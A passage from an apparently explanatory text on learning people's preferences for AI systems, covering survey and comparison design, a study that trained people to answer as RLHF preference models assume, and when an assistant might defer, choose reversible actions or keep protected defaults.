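Open conversation can reveal reasons that fixed answers don't show. When Wuttke and colleagues asked how far to restrict immigration, supporters of two German parties, the SPD and the FDP, gave fairly similar average answers (5.2 and 6.6 on an 11-point scale). But social cohesion made up 19% of what SPD supporters raised in the interviews, compared with 9% for FDP supporters. An AI system that learned people's reasons could better predict their answers to new questions, although this study didn't test that.

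In a *deliberative panel*, a sample of the public receives information about an issue and time to discuss it before answering. This could help people without a settled opinion form one. But confident speakers carry more weight in the discussion, as Sanders described, and the panel's conclusions may no longer match what the rest of the public thinks. Collecting private answers before and after the discussion would show whose views had changed.

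Wider recruitment helps people who are missing from the data, but not those who are present and hard to read. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* shows that even a representative sample may not be enough, because the guarantee for each group depends on how many of its own members answer. If a group makes up 1% of the population, the total sample must be 100 times the number of members needed from that group, unless the developer recruits extra people from it.

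Offering "don't know" in a survey changes who gives an opinion, and comparisons can include a similar option. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could call two replies "about the same", and did so in 148 of 821 judgments. Felix could use this option to show that he doesn't mind, which would distinguish him from Elena without repeated questions. A separate "I can't tell" option would also help, since that answer suggests a problem with the question. Researchers shouldn't use either option as an easy way to drop hesitant people from the data.

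### Training people to answer as the model expects

Developers usually try to make their model of how people choose fit people better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead tried to get people to choose in the way a model assumes. They taught people a simple driving game that gives points for collecting coins and reaching a destination and takes away one point for each move. People then compared short stretches of driving.

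A person could judge driving in the game by the points collected along the way or by how good the driver's decisions were. A driver who picks up coins while heading away from the destination does well by the first rule and badly by the second. The researchers tried to get people to use one rule or the other, and checked whether a learner that assumed the same rule could recover the game's values.

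| What the researchers changed | Rule | People in the group | Answers fit the rule better | Learned values improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's score under the rule | Points | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| | Decisions | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people the rule | Points | 10 | Yes | No |
| | Decisions | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught the rule, then switched to another game | Points | 10 | Yes | Yes |
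| | Decisions | 10 | No | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Points | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| | Decisions | 9 | No significant change | Yes |

The first method isn't practical, because a developer who could display the true scores wouldn't need to ask anyone. Teaching people the decision rule is practical, but learning it and then a second game seems to have tired them out. Rewording the question is easiest. The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with questions such as "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" In a version of the game with an element of chance, neither new wording significantly moved people toward the intended rule, and one significantly moved them toward a different rule.

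Training may change the preference it is meant to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change only how people express their values, but their experiment can't show what would happen to values people already held, because it used a game's points, which the researchers had taught everyone beforehand. If a developer taught Ana to compare answers by counting useful facts, her choices would become more consistent, but she might also start choosing long answers that she doesn't want to read.

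The group that learned the points rule gave answers that fit the model better, but the learner recovered worse values from them. In the training and rewording experiments, the researchers replaced people who failed checks of attention or understanding. If developers did the same, they would exclude some of the hard-to-read people whom training might have helped. A fairer test would use people's own preferences, keep everyone in, and later ask them whether they liked the resulting system.

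### Acting on an uncertain reading

Sometimes a learner has to act before it can find out what a person wants. It can then *defer*, which means letting the person decide. For a personal assistant in the reliability model, a perfect answer would be worth at most 0.04τ for someone with r = 0.8, 0.15τ for r = 0.4 and 0.27τ for r = 0.1. An assistant that asks whenever an answer could be worth more than the interruption will therefore interrupt hard-to-read people most. This is reasonable if they can answer once the question is clear, but otherwise it adds to their burden and teaches the assistant little.

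Another response is to choose an action that the person can easily reverse. Suppose the cooking assistant is 60% sure that a visitor wants a long answer. If getting the wrong length is a loss of 1 unit to the visitor, a long answer has an expected loss of 0.4 units. If the assistant gives a short answer with a button for more detail, and pressing the button is a loss of 0.1 units, the expected loss is 0.06 units. The short answer is better even though the visitor probably wants the long one. The same reasoning could favor starting Elena on the weaker pain relief. If it isn't enough, a nurse can give her more, but nobody can quickly undo a strong dose when her children arrive.

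Acting on a doubtful guess can also be worse than not personalizing at all. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared replies that used their personal information with replies that didn't. When the chatbot was told to use the information wherever possible, people preferred the plain reply 49% of the time and the personalized one 35%. When it was allowed to use the information only where that would clearly improve the answer, they preferred the plain reply 41% of the time and the personalized one 43%. The researchers had selected questions where the information made a large difference, so these figures don't reflect ordinary use.

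Some mistakes are serious enough to justify a *protected default*, a rule that stays in place whatever the learner infers about the majority's wishes. The college chatbot could always mention the Pell Grant. If the reminder benefits 5% of students by 10 units each and inconveniences the rest by 0.1 units each, the average gain across all students is 0.5 units and the average loss is just under 0.1. But a developer who bases the default on what most users choose will reproduce the original problem, because the learner's estimate for a hard-to-read person is already close to the average. The developer has to ask instead who could be badly hurt if the guess is wrong, which requires evidence about people's circumstances as well as their clicks.
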